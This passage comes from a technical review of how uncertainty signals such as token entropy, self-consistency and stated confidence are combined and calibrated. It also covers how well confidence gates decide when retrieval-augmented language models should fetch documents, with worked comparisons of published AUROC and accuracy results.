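Repeated sampling is the most compute-intensive part of most combinations. *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* puts the computation for semantic entropy at 5 to 10 times that for token entropy. A gate can avoid much of this computation by first checking the signals that need no repeated sampling. It answers if they indicate clearly high confidence, retrieves if they indicate clearly low confidence, and draws samples only in between. If the gate decides 70% of questions without sampling, and ten samples take ten times as much computation as one answer, the extra computation averages three answers per question instead of ten.

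The gate never draws samples for an answer with high token confidence, even when those samples would have disagreed. Checking the most computationally demanding signals last therefore reduces the computation used on doubtful answers but does not protect against confident errors.

Another option is to predict the compute-intensive signal instead of computing it directly. *Predictive Prefetching* reports that small classifiers on hidden states reach a correlation of 0.82 with semantic entropy and add less than a millisecond per token. In CoCoA Light, Vashurin and colleagues use a small network to estimate the disagreement from the hidden states of one answer. The network learns from the model's own samples, so it needs no graded answers.

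### New questions and new models

A rule that works on the developer's test questions can fail after release. Two independent signals that each achieve 0.70 reach 0.77 when summed. If one of them becomes worthless on the new questions, the sum falls to 0.64, which is worse than the 0.70 from the other signal alone.

The rule's performance can change even if each signal keeps its own effect. *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models* simulated populations that differed only in how closely two predictors of disease were correlated. Unlike in the table above, the AUROC rose with correlation, from 0.64 at −0.2 to 0.68 at 0.4, because the simulation held fixed what each predictor adds to the other. The table instead holds fixed how well each does alone.

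Switching models can also mean replacing one of the signals. Guo and colleagues ask open models for their confidence in the middle of their reasoning, but some commercial models don't allow that, so they trained a small network to estimate those models' confidence from the text. Its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.83 for the confidence that open models stated. Weights fitted to the better signal would give the substitute too much influence.

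Rules without fitted weights avoid that problem but still depend on the task. Vashurin and colleagues acknowledge that samples of creative writing should differ, and that a general similarity measure may miss small errors in precise work. For example, it might rate the drug targets KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D as almost the same answer.

The best response is to grade the model's answers to a sample of questions from actual use, then compare the combined score with each signal alone. If one signal has stopped working, the developer can reduce its weight or drop it. No weighting helps when all the signals fail together, as they can on specialist questions.

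### Why the combined score needs its own calibration

Combining two calibrated scores does not generally produce a calibrated score. Suppose a model answers half of all questions correctly, and two independent, calibrated signals each give an answer a 0.8 chance of being right. Each signal multiplies the odds by four, so the combined odds are 16 to 1, a chance of 0.94. Averaging the signals gives 0.8, which is too low. If the second signal duplicates the first, however, 0.8 is correct and multiplying the odds gives a figure that is too high. The correct figure depends on how much the signals overlap, which calibrating each one separately does not measure.

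Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, prove that a weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated if every weight is above zero. For right and wrong answers, a short argument shows why. A calibrated forecast has a covariance with the outcome equal to its own variance. Averaging two forecasts p₁ and p₂ also averages their covariances with the outcome, but the variance of the result is smaller than the average variance:

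variance of the average = average variance − ¼ × variance of (p₁ − p₂)

Unless the forecasts are identical, the variance of their average is smaller than its covariance with whether the answer is right, so the averaged values are too close to the overall share of right answers.

That caution can be useful when the original scores are overconfident. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) reports that averaging can then improve calibration, but the result may stay overconfident if the forecasts are too alike. Scores that all come from one language model could well be too alike.

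A product such as CoCoA isn't a probability, because it includes −log of the answer's probability, which has no upper limit. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) clips the raw values and rescales them to run from 0 to 1, but this does not calibrate them.

To calibrate a combined score, a developer has to compare it with graded answers. After fitting their logistic rule, Dang and colleagues shift its constant until average confidence equals the share of right answers, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Individual confidence scores can still be too high or too low if these errors cancel out in the average. For example, if half the answers have a confidence of 0.9 and are right 80% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.5 and are right 60% of the time, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, but the expected calibration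 error is 0.1.

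## Experiments that compare combined and single scores

A fair test compares a combined score with the best single score that uses the same amount of computation. Otherwise, a gain from extra samples or a better-trained detector can be mistaken for a gain from combining scores. Few experiments keep everything else equal, so the reported gains need to be broken down by cause.

### Gains from the same set of answers

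Reasoning models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which makes each extra sample expensive. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, measured how much a few samples reveal about correctness. Three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters answered questions from 17 tasks in mathematics, other sciences and the humanities. Each model wrote ten answers per question, each with a stated confidence. The researchers then repeatedly drew two, five or eight of the ten at random and calculated three scores:

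- verbalized confidence, averaged over the samples that gave the most common answer
- self-consistency
- the plain average of those two numbers

The table gives the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones, averaged over models and tasks.

| Score and samples | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence, 2 | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Self-consistency, 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
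| Combined, 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Verbalized confidence, 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Self-consistency, 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined, 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

The combination with two samples beat either signal alone with eight samples in all three averages and in 14 of the 17 tasks. The exceptions were law, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), and problems from the AIME mathematics competition.

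Del and colleagues report a gain of 12.9 points (0.129) in mathematics, but they compare two samples with one. The gain over verbalized confidence from the same two samples is 0.108 in mathematics, 0.044 in the other sciences and 0.045 in the humanities.

The mathematics figure also depends heavily on AIME, which has only 60 problems but counts for a third of the average, as much as each of two tests with more than 1,300 questions. The combination raised the AUROC from 0.672 to 0.895 on AIME, but by only 0.044 and 0.058 on the two larger tests, similar to its gains in the other subjects. One of the models solved about 96% of the AIME problems, so its AUROC there depends on only two or three wrong answers. The evidence therefore supports a gain of roughly 0.04 to 0.06 for the same amount of compute.

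The arithmetic of two samples helps explain the gain. Self-consistency is 1 if the two answers match and 0.5 if they differ. If two matching answers have a stated confidence of 0.80, their combined score is 0.90. If the answers differ and the chosen one has a stated confidence of 0.95, the combined score is only 0.725. A differing pair can outrank a matching pair only if its stated confidence is more than 0.5 higher. In practice, the rule mostly ranks matching pairs first and uses stated confidence to order the answers within each group. Two different answers to such questions can't both be right, so disagreement reveals some errors that have high stated confidence.

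This may also be why the weights hardly mattered. Del and colleagues varied the weight on self-consistency and found nearly the same AUROC for any mixture that kept a reasonable share of both signals, so equal weights would work here.

Another comparison at equal cost comes from Baghaei Potraghloo, Heidari Sorkhehdizaj and colleagues (2026), in *Free Lunch Uncertainty*. Their decoding method extends 32 partial solutions to a problem in parallel, copying the promising ones and dropping others along the way. A single run supplies four confidence signals without further model calls:

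- the log-probability of the solution that the system returns
- the mean entropy of its tokens
- the agreement among the 32 final answers
- a new score that adds up Rényi entropy over all the steps

Rényi entropy is a family of measures that includes ordinary entropy. The version that worked best, of order ½, gives more weight to unlikely tokens:

Rényi entropy of order ½ = 2 × log(sum over all tokens of √probability)

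If one token has a probability of 0.98 and two others have 0.01 each, ordinary entropy is 0.11 and this version is 0.35. The second measure is therefore more sensitive to alternatives with low but nonzero probabilities.

On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the new score had an AUROC of 0.844 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A logistic regression on all four signals reached 0.878. Both figures come from cross-validation, which tests the regression on problems not used to fit it.

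Most of this gain came from combining the three older signals. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues added the new score to a regression on those signals, the AUROC rose by only 0.001 to 0.023 across eight combinations of model and test set. In the MATH500 example, the older signals together must therefore have reached at least 0.855, while the best of them scored 0.805 alone. Combining them added at least 0.05, more than twice what the new score contributed.

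Some of that 0.05 may reflect length. The log-probability is a total over the solution and the mean entropy is an average, so together they carry information about its length. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.678. The 0.878 result covers only one model on one test set, and the signals require no extra computation only if the system already runs 32 solutions in parallel.

### Separating combination from better modeling

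Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, reports a much larger improvement from a detector that examines every word of a text. The detector reaches an AUROC of 0.840, while no single signal exceeds 0.641. Less than half of that difference comes from combining signals in the ordinary sense.

The detector uses RAGTruth, the collection of texts based on supplied documents, and looks for words that the documents contradict or don't support. It calculates 33 features for each word. Twenty are text statistics, such as whether the word appears in the source. Seven come from a model that predicts whether the source implies or contradicts the sentence containing the word. The other six measure how unlikely the word is according to a small outside language model. The table shows the improvement from the best single feature to the full detector.

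| Detector | AUROC | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Best single feature | 0.641 | |
| All features, logistic regression on each word | 0.730 | 0.089 |
| All features, neural network on each word | 0.765 | 0.035 |
| Sequence model, words shuffled | 0.791 | 0.026 |
| Sequence model, words in order | 0.840 | 0.049 |

Combining features with a weighted sum raises the result to 0.730. The sequence model, which reads neighboring words, adds the remaining 0.110. Of that gain, 0.035 comes from a more flexible rule for combining the features of one word, and 0.075 comes from access to other words. Neighboring words help because unsupported words come in runs. The next word is unsupported 90% of the time after an unsupported word, compared with 0.6% after a supported one.

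The 0.089 gain also overstates the value of mixing different kinds of signal, since many of the features measure similar things. A regression on the text statistics alone reached 0.702, so the other two kinds of signal added 0.028. In a single training run, the sequence model reached 0.832 with text statistics and 0.845 with all the features, a gain of 0.013.

Itkin found a clearer benefit from combining different kinds of signal in a test on RAGTruth texts written by open models. The 33 features scored 0.819, and features based on the attention patterns of another model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.838. A detector that used both sets scored 0.866.

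These results don't transfer easily to a retrieval gate. Most of the useful features compare a text with its source documents, which a closed-book answer doesn't have. The feature closest to a confidence score, the outside model's entropy, had an AUROC of only 0.551. The sequence model's lead over logistic regression also shrank from 0.110 to 0.016 when Itkin trained on RAGTruth and tested on another dataset.

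### Signals that overlap

The gain was smaller on short factual questions, which are closer to the questions a gate usually handles. To test whether agreement among ten sampled answers adds anything to first-token confidence, Gabriel and Wang combined the two with logistic regression. The last column of the table gives the increase in AUROC over first-token confidence alone.

| Model and test set | First token | Agreement | Correlation | Gain |
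|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, PopQA | 0.887 | 0.874 | 0.76 | 0.017 |
| Mistral, PopQA | 0.842 | 0.775 | 0.59 | 0.009 |
| Qwen, PopQA | 0.895 | 0.867 | 0.75 | 0.012 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.794 | 0.778 | 0.74 | 0.019 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.727 | 0.724 | 0.54 | 0.045 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.772 | 0.741 | 0.67 | 0.024 |

The average gain was 0.021. Correlation alone doesn't explain the differences in gain, which is largest where the correlation is lowest but smallest where it is second lowest. The two Mistral rows differ mainly in how good the signals are. On TriviaQA the two signals are almost equally good, while on PopQA agreement is much weaker and adds less. With the best weights, the two-signal model from the previous section predicts gains of about 0.03 for TriviaQA and 0.01 for PopQA, fairly close to the measured gains.

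Whether the gain of 0.021 is worthwhile depends on what the system already computes. A system that uses only first-token confidence would have to sample ten more answers per question to add agreement. If the system already samples answers, it can add first-token confidence with almost no extra computation, which raises the average AUROC from 0.793 for agreement alone to about 0.841.

Scores can overlap much more than this. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (Ghinassi, La and Ong, 2026) studied two models that accept sound, images and video, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and MiniCPM-o 4.5. Each model answered 3,730 questions six times. A separate model converted the media and every reasoning step into vectors. The main scores measure five geometric properties of these vectors, such as how close each step is to the next, or to the picture or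 sound in the question.

Each score then weights the votes of the six answers. If four answers choose B with a weight of 0.8 each and two choose C with a weight of 0.6 each, the confidence in B is 3.2 / 4.4 = 0.73, compared with 0.67 from a plain count.

The resulting confidence values had an average correlation of 0.906 for Gemini and 0.942 for MiniCPM, partly because every score reweights the same six votes. The combination method first fitted a logistic regression, then replaced it with the best single score whenever that score did better on a validation set. With Gemini, the method averaged an AUROC of 0.605, compared with 0.610 for the best single score and 0.593 for plain self-consistency. None of the combination rules that Ghinassi and colleagues tried beat choosing one geometric score.

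The geometric scores correlated much more weakly, at 0.408 and 0.229, with measures of how widely the six final answers' vectors spread out. The two kinds of score also failed on different questions. On Gemini's audio questions, self-consistency scored 0.451, which is below chance, as did the geometric scores, which depend on the same votes, while the spread of the answers scored 0.665. On open-ended questions that combined sound and images, the spread scored only 0.589 and the best geometric score reached 0.688. A hybrid of the two kinds was not below chance on any set of questions, but its results varied more and its calibration was worse.

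Del and colleagues found a similar pattern in reasoning models. The rank correlation between verbalized confidence and self-consistency was lowest with few samples and in mathematics, where combining them helped most. As they drew more samples, the correlation rose and the gain from combining generally shrank. Some of that rise may be mechanical, because self-consistency from two samples has only two values and can't reflect small differences in stated confidence. Such coarse scores also produce many ties, which another signal can break even if it adds little information about what the model knows.

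The size of the gain therefore depends on how the signals arise. Verbalized confidence is the model's assessment of one attempt, while self-consistency can show that a second attempt reached a different answer. First-token confidence and agreement among short answers both largely measure how the model spreads its probability over possible answers. The number of signals is a poor guide to how much information a combination contains, since five signals taken from the same reasoning text can provide little more information than one.

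### Combined signals in retrieval systems

*AB-RAG* describes a system that uses a combined score to control retrieval. It first fetches five passages, answers the question and calculates its confidence. If the score is below 0.6, it adds five more passages and tries again, up to three rounds in total. The score is a weighted sum:

confidence = 0.7 × certainty + 0.05 × similarity + 0.25 × spread

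Certainty is the mean token probability for the small Qwen model and the agreement among three samples for Llama and Claude Haiku. Similarity compares the vector of the answer with that of the passages. Spread is the variance of the search system's relevance scores for the passages. The table shows the AUROC of each signal and of the combination, with 200 questions per row.

| Model and test set | Certainty | Similarity | Spread | Combined |
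|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HotpotQA | 0.607 | 0.517 | 0.429 | 0.600 |
| Llama, HotpotQA | 0.651 | 0.568 | 0.550 | 0.644 |
| Claude Haiku, HotpotQA | 0.769 | 0.353 | 0.572 | 0.682 |
| Claude Haiku, TriviaQA | 0.776 | 0.374 | 0.594 | 0.733 |

In every row, the combination has a lower AUROC than certainty alone. The comparison is approximate, because the published figures for single and combined signals may cover answers from different retrieval rounds.

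Similarity was close to chance for Qwen and well below it for Claude Haiku. *AB-RAG* attributes the failure to comparing answers of a few words with long passages. That explains Qwen's result better than Claude Haiku's, where higher similarity tended to go with wrong answers. The grading may have contributed, since it marks "Wichita, Kansas" as wrong when the reference answer is "Wichita". A longer answer probably has a vector more like a passage's, so it could score higher on similarity but be marked wrong for its extra words.

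The first design subtracted the spread signal, on the theory that scattered relevance scores meant an uncertain search. That version of the signal alone had an AUROC of 0.427 for Claude Haiku on HotpotQA. The later design added the spread, on the theory that scattered scores mean the search has separated good passages from bad ones, and the AUROC rose to 0.573.

Testing signals separately is good practice, but this test is weak evidence for the new sign. Reversing a score always turns an AUROC of x into 1 − x, so the second figure follows from the first. With 200 questions, the standard error is about 0.04, so neither figure is clearly different from chance. The new sign also gives Qwen an AUROC of 0.429 on the same dataset, so the old sign would have worked better for that model.

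With the published weights, the two weaker signals have almost no effect on the decision for Llama and Claude Haiku. With three samples, certainty can only be 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so a change in one sample moves the total by 0.23. Similarity and spread together can move it by at most about 0.11. At a threshold of 0.6, the system therefore stops when all three samples agree and retrieves more when they don't, as a gate based on agreement alone would. However, *AB-RAG* reports a confidence of 0.41 for one question, which these weights can't produce, so the experiments may have used earlier weights.

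With Claude Haiku on TriviaQA, the adaptive version scored 40.0% exact matches, compared with 35.5% for the version with a fixed ten passages. But the adaptive version made about 1,086 model calls, and the fixed version made 600. The 95% confidence interval for the adaptive result, 33.5% to 47.0%, also includes the fixed version's score. The comparison doesn't show what the combined score contributed, because it leaves out a version that uses certainty alone.

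*Thinker* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses a different design, which combines two yes-or-no checks. Its model is trained to break complex questions into simple ones, and it first answers each simple question from memory. The system then prompts the model to judge whether its answer is true, and separately checks whether the lowest token probability in the answer reaches a threshold. This is an "any" rule, since the system retrieves if either check fails.

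With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Thinker averaged 45.2% exact matches across seven question sets, compared with 41.1% for the next-best system with results on all seven. Its advantage came mostly from questions that require several facts. On TriviaQA and PopQA, which have simpler questions, a competing system called ZeroSearch scored slightly higher. The overall scores can't isolate the effect of the two checks, because Thinker also differs from its competitors in how it divides up questions and how Xu and colleagues trained it.

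### From correct answers to useful retrievals

Apart from the two on retrieval systems, these studies measure how well a score predicts correctness or detects unsupported text. They do not measure how much the score would improve decisions about when to retrieve.

For a rough estimate of that gain, suppose a model answers 54% of questions correctly without documents and a gate retrieves for 40% of questions. If the scores are normally distributed, raising the AUROC from 0.758 to 0.802, as Del and colleagues did on science questions, would lead the gate to retrieve for about 1.7 more questions per 100 that the model would get wrong and 1.7 fewer that it would get right.

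Each such swap adds a chance of a rescue and removes a chance of a harm, so its expected gain in right answers is the sum of the two rates. That sum is 0.56 in Dong and colleagues' figures for Qwen3-8B with Wikipedia passages, so the combined gate would produce about one more right answer per 100 questions. With their small pool of passages, the sum is 0.80 and the gain would be about 1.4 right answers per 100 questions.

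This estimate assumes that retrieval corrects the newly selected answers as often as the others. That is doubtful in mathematics, because documents seldom fix calculation errors. Law and history depend more on recalling facts, and the two-sample combination scored lowest in those subjects in the study by Del and colleagues, at 0.654 and 0.693.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues measured the benefit of extra computation rather than retrieval. They divided the MATH500 problems into three equal groups by the entropy score from a run with 8 parallel solutions, then reran all the problems with 64. Averaged over three runs, accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points in the most confident group and rose by 2.4 in the middle group and 2.6 in the least confident. The last two gains are nearly the same, although the least confident group had far more wrong answers left to correct. A score can therefore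 be better at identifying difficult problems than at identifying those where extra help would improve the answer.

None of these results directly compares a combined gate with the best single-signal gate when both are allowed the same number of model calls and retrievals. Dong and colleagues also built a combined pre-retrieval model, which the next section covers with the retrieval systems. A direct test would answer every question with and without documents, and would use a separate set of questions to choose both the best single signal and the weights of the combination. It would then hold both gates to the same limits on calls and retrievals. It would also need many questions, because if the true difference is one right answer per 100, a 200-question test like those in *AB-RAG* would be expected to show a difference of only two answers.

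## Retrieval systems guided by confidence

Three studies tested confidence gates in complete question-answering systems, and their results, read separately, seem to conflict about whether gates are worth using. Each study used a different baseline, and a gate can look good compared with a system that makes thirty model calls per question but poor compared with one that reads two passages every time.

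### Simple scores and elaborate systems

Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared 35 methods of adaptive retrieval, of which eight were published systems and 27 were gates built from standard uncertainty scores. All 35 used Llama 3.1 8B to write the answers and the same keyword search engine to find Wikipedia passages. Each gate has the model answer without retrieval and calculates the uncertainty score. The gate then searches once if a small classifier, trained on questions with known answers, predicts from the score that the answer is wrong.

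FLARE and DRAGIN can search several times while the model writes. SeaKR estimates the model's uncertainty from its hidden states and, after a search, keeps the passage that reduces that uncertainty most.

The test used 500 questions from each of six sets. Natural Questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA have single-hop questions, whose answer is usually in one document. 2WikiMultiHopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue have multi-hop questions, which require facts from several documents. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained the reference answer, and the range of model calls per question across the six sets. The entropy gate uses the highest token entropy in the closed-book answer. The ideal gate uses advance knowledge of whether that answer is right.

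| Method | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 44.6 | 17.6 | 63.6 | 31.8 | 28.6 | 10.6 | 1 |
| Always retrieve | 49.6 | 31.2 | 61.0 | 37.4 | 41.0 | 10.0 | 1 |
| FLARE | 45.0 | 23.8 | 64.8 | 42.4 | 37.2 | 9.0 | 2.1–5.1 |
| DRAGIN | 48.0 | 29.8 | 66.6 | 45.6 | 43.0 | 13.4 | 4.1–6.3 |
| SeaKR | 40.6 | 26.8 | 65.6 | 39.8 | 42.4 | 11.8 | 9.9–14.6 |
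| Entropy gate | 50.6 | 31.2 | 65.0 | 37.6 | 41.4 | 10.0 | 1.2–2.0 |
| Ideal gate | 60.8 | 36.0 | 73.6 | 50.0 | 46.0 | 16.4 | 1.4–1.9 |

On the single-hop sets, the entropy gate beat all three published systems on Natural Questions and SQuAD. DRAGIN was 1.6 percentage points ahead on TriviaQA, but it made 4.1 model calls and 2.1 searches per question, compared with 1.2 calls and 0.2 searches for the gate. Each accuracy figure has a standard deviation of up to about 2 points, so the small differences are weak evidence. The difference in computation is much clearer. FLARE and DRAGIN took about 18 hours each to run and SeaKR took 6, while calculating all the uncertainty scores took less than one hour in total.

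The call counts are too low for some of the other gates. A gate based on lexical similarity compares the wording of several sampled answers, but the paper reports 1.6 calls per question for it on Natural Questions. That equals one closed-book answer plus a second answer for the 58% of questions sent to retrieval, so it seems to leave out the samples. The entropy gate needs only one closed-book answer, so its count is realistic.

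The published systems did better on multi-hop questions. DRAGIN scored 8 points higher than the entropy gate on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the gate retrieved for 95% of questions and so was nearly equivalent to always retrieving. A single search is often not enough for such questions. If a user asks where the director of a certain film was born, the first search may find only the film's page, and the system then needs a second search using the director's name.

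Repeated searching probably explains this lead better than confidence does. IRCoT, which searches again after each reasoning step until it has an answer, uses no confidence score, yet it reached 45.4% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 43.8% on HotpotQA, about the same as DRAGIN. DRAGIN's signal was also nearly useless for finding knowledge gaps, judging by its AUROC for separating right closed-book answers from wrong ones.

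| Method | Single-hop sets | Multi-hop sets |
|---|---|---|
| FLARE | 0.57–0.59 | 0.51–0.62 |
| DRAGIN | 0.52–0.58 | 0.46–0.51 |
| SeaKR | 0.64–0.78 | 0.37–0.56 |
| Entropy gate | 0.62–0.71 | 0.62–0.69 |

SeaKR's signal ranked TriviaQA questions best, with an AUROC of 0.78, but the system did not skip retrieval for any of them. Moskvoretskii and colleagues kept the threshold from SeaKR's original paper, and the scores for all single-hop questions fell on the side that triggered a search.

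All the real gates performed far worse than the ideal one. On Natural Questions, the ideal gate scored 11.2 points higher than always retrieving, and the entropy gate scored 1.0 point higher. On TriviaQA, never retrieving was better than always retrieving, and the ideal gate improved on it by 10.0 points and the entropy gate by 1.4. Even the ideal gate retrieves more often than it needs to, because it retrieves for every wrong closed-book answer. On Natural Questions, that is 55% of questions, although retrieval corrects the answer for only 16%.

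### A gate that uses every score

Hybrid, one of the 27 gates, directly tests combining signals by giving a classifier all the other scores, including token probabilities, agreement between samples, P(True) and measures based on hidden states. Moskvoretskii and colleagues ranked it among the top five for both answer accuracy and AUROC. Averaged over the six sets, however, the system answered 39.1% of questions correctly with Hybrid, 39.3% with the entropy gate and 39.4% with lexical similarity. On 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA, Hybrid did slightly worse than always retrieving.

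Hybrid was also the gate most sensitive to the choice of classifier. The main results use each gate's best classifier out of five types, ranging from a plain threshold to a small neural network. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues averaged over the five types instead, Hybrid's mean accuracy rank fell from 11.3 to 25.7 out of 27, the largest drop of any gate. The importance of Hybrid's inputs also varied between question sets. The importance of median token probability was −0.43 on Natural Questions and +0.69 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. One would expect such unstable weights from a rule fitted to many overlapping scores.

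### Moving a gate to new questions

Gates with a single score also performed worse on new questions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues trained each gate's classifier on one question set and tested it on the others. Answer accuracy usually fell by less than 4%, but the share of questions that a gate correctly classified as known or unknown sometimes fell by almost half.

The lexical similarity gate did worst when trained on MuSiQue and tested on TriviaQA, where its classification accuracy fell by 48.6%. Llama gets 89% of MuSiQue questions wrong, so the gate apparently learned to retrieve every time. Llama can answer 64% of TriviaQA questions, and that rule wrongly treats them all as knowledge gaps. Yet answer accuracy fell by only 5.6%, to about the 61.0% achieved by always retrieving, because most of the extra searches did no harm.

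The opposite error, retrieving too rarely, was more harmful. Answer accuracy fell by 19.5% when the gate was trained on TriviaQA, where the model seldom needs retrieval, and then used on SQuAD, where it needs documents for most questions. Changing the training set does not alter the scores, so these failures come from the rule that turns a score into a decision. Developers who apply a gate to new questions should therefore retune the threshold and, if retrieval usually helps, prefer too many searches to too few.

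The company MTS AI had people rate the usefulness of answers to 1,659 questions from real users as 0, 0.5 or 1. The average was 0.442 without retrieval and 0.736 when the model always retrieved. The ideal gate reached only 0.743, so no gate could have made the answers much more useful than always retrieving did. The ideal gate retrieved for 48% of questions, so a gate could still have avoided about half the searches. But the real gates that scored within 0.01 of always retrieving searched for 91% to 99% of questions. A gate based on mean token entropy searched for 42% and scored 0.601, which is better than the 0.565 expected from retrieving for a random 42% but much worse than always retrieving.

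### Stated confidence in commercial models

Sah and colleagues used the same six question sets, again with 500 questions from each, to test GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. None of the three returned usable token probabilities, so the gate relied on verbalized confidence:

1. A probe call asks for a provisional answer and a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. If the confidence reaches the model's threshold, the system returns the provisional answer.
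3. Otherwise, it searches for up to five passages and makes a second call to answer the question with them.

Each question set had its own small collection of 6,299 to 17,687 documents, so the search was easier than one over all of Wikipedia. The table averages results over the 9,000 question-model pairs. F1 gives partial credit for words that an answer shares with the reference answer.

| Policy | F1 | Passages per question | Tokens per question |
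|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0.401 | 0 | 529 |
| Always retrieve | 0.467 | 4.97 | 1,202 |
| Confidence gate | 0.483 | 3.95 | 1,540 |
| Random questions, same number as the gate | 0.459 | 3.93 | |
| Better of the two fixed policies on every question | 0.523 | 3.97 | |

Sah and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the highest F1 on separate validation questions. These were 1.0 for GPT-5.5 and Gemini and 0.9 for Claude. Such high thresholds make sense because the models overstate their confidence, with an ECE of 0.43 to 0.53. An answer with a stated confidence of 0.95 is much less than 95% likely to be right, so retrieval may still be worthwhile.

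Across all six sets, GPT-5.5's gate retrieved for nearly every question (98.5%), while Gemini's retrieved for 62.8% and Claude's for 75.9%. Replaying the recorded answers with a threshold of 1.0 raised Claude's rate to 99.9%. Roughly a quarter of Claude's confidence figures must therefore lie between 0.9 and 1.0, so a small change in the threshold determines whether those questions go to retrieval.

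### Why so few comparisons were significant

The gate had a higher F1 than always retrieving in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and question set, but only three of the 18 differences remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The gate scored 0.034 higher with GPT-5.5 on Natural Questions and 0.024 higher with Claude on SQuAD, while always retrieving scored 0.046 higher with Gemini on Natural Questions.

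The correction is strict because Sah and colleagues ran 54 tests, three for each combination. Under Holm's method, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/54, or about 0.0009, and the limit rises slowly for the others. Most of the differences were also small, and each test had only 500 questions. When the gate retrieves for nearly every question, its results can't differ much from those of always retrieving.

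That makes the significant result for GPT-5.5 suspicious. Its gate retrieved for 98.8% of the 500 Natural Questions examples, skipping only six. Even if skipping had turned all six answers from completely wrong to completely right, F1 would have risen by 0.012. At least 0.022 of the 0.034 gain must have another cause. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, GPT-5.5's gate retrieved for every question and still scored 0.015 higher than always retrieving.

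Random variation between calls is one possible cause. The gate and the always-retrieve policy made separate calls for the same questions, and GPT-5.5's interface rejected a temperature of 0, so its answers could differ between calls. Across all six sets, GPT-5.5's gate gained an average of 0.016 while selecting almost nothing. The gain for all three models together was the same, so the overall lead over always retrieving is weak evidence that selection improves answers.

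The random control also gets its answers differently from the gate. It retrieves for as many questions as the gate but reuses answers recorded from the two fixed policies. The gate made its own calls, and when it skipped retrieval, it returned the answer from the structured probe prompt. Its 0.024 lead over random selection may therefore come partly from the different prompt or the new calls, as well as from choosing the right questions. A better control would run the same probe but choose when to retrieve at random instead of by stated confidence.

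Replaying recorded answers removes that problem, because every answer comes from the fixed policies and confidence only determines which one is used. For Gemini with a threshold of 1.0, the replay retrieved for 62.6% of questions and had an F1 of 0.500. Always retrieving also averaged 0.500, and random selection at the gate's rates would average about 0.484. The comparison is approximate, because the replay leaves out questions where the probe returned no readable confidence. The results suggest that using Gemini's stated confidence can avoid more than a third of the searches without lowering F1, but does not improve F1 over always retrieving.

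The gate used 20.4% fewer passages than always retrieving but 28.2% more tokens. The gap between the two policies implies that the probe adds roughly 590 tokens per question, about half of what always retrieving uses. A gate would have to skip retrieval on about half of all questions to save tokens, and this one skipped it on 21%.

### Gates and the best simple policy

Always retrieving five passages is an easy baseline to beat if two would work as well. Dong and colleagues therefore compared gates with the best simple policy, which either reads a fixed number of passages for every question or chooses randomly between two fixed numbers. Every policy had the same cap on the average number of passages per question. They selected each policy on four fifths of the questions, tested it on the rest and averaged the results over 20 splits.

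The gates used the average log-probability of the closed-book answer to decide whether the model should read zero, one or five passages. Each of the seven settings had about 2,000 questions. The documents came from either the small pools or the Wikipedia index. The table shows the gate's lead over the best simple policy in percentage points. In the last column, the simple policy is allowed as much time as the gate, including the time for the gate's probe call.

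| Model, questions and source | Cap of half a passage | Cap of two passages | Cap of two, equal time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, TriviaQA, pool | +7.5 | +1.1 | −3.0 |
| 8B, Natural Questions, pool | +5.4 | +0.2 | −3.3 |
| 8B, MS MARCO, pool | +2.1 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| 8B, TriviaQA, Wikipedia | +3.7 | +5.1 | +4.4 |
| 8B, Natural Questions, Wikipedia | +2.9 | +0.6 | −2.7 |
| 32B, TriviaQA, Wikipedia | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
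| 32B, Natural Questions, Wikipedia | +1.2 | +3.5 | +3.2 |

When retrieval was capped at an average of half a passage per question, the gate was significantly better than the simple policy in all seven settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 points. On TriviaQA with pools, the simple policy gives one passage to a random half of the questions and gets about 65.9% right. The gate instead gives a passage to the half with the lowest confidence, where the passage is more likely to correct a wrong answer.

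There is no need to ration passages once the cap allows one for every question. With pools, where retrieval rarely harms an answer, the gate's gain over the simple policy almost disappeared at that cap. When the simple policy could also read two or three passages for every question, the gate did worse, trailing by 1.3 points on TriviaQA at a cap of two passages and by 2.1 points on Natural Questions at a cap of three.

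With Wikipedia, a gate can also gain by avoiding harmful retrievals. The clearest case is Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, where the gate skipped retrieval for 61% of questions and led by 5.1 points at a cap of two. The lead was about the same under exact match and F1. On Natural Questions, the same model gained only 0.6 points, which was not significant. Retrieving five passages raises accuracy there from 23.7% to 32.3%, so wrongly skipping retrieval is more likely to lose a right answer.

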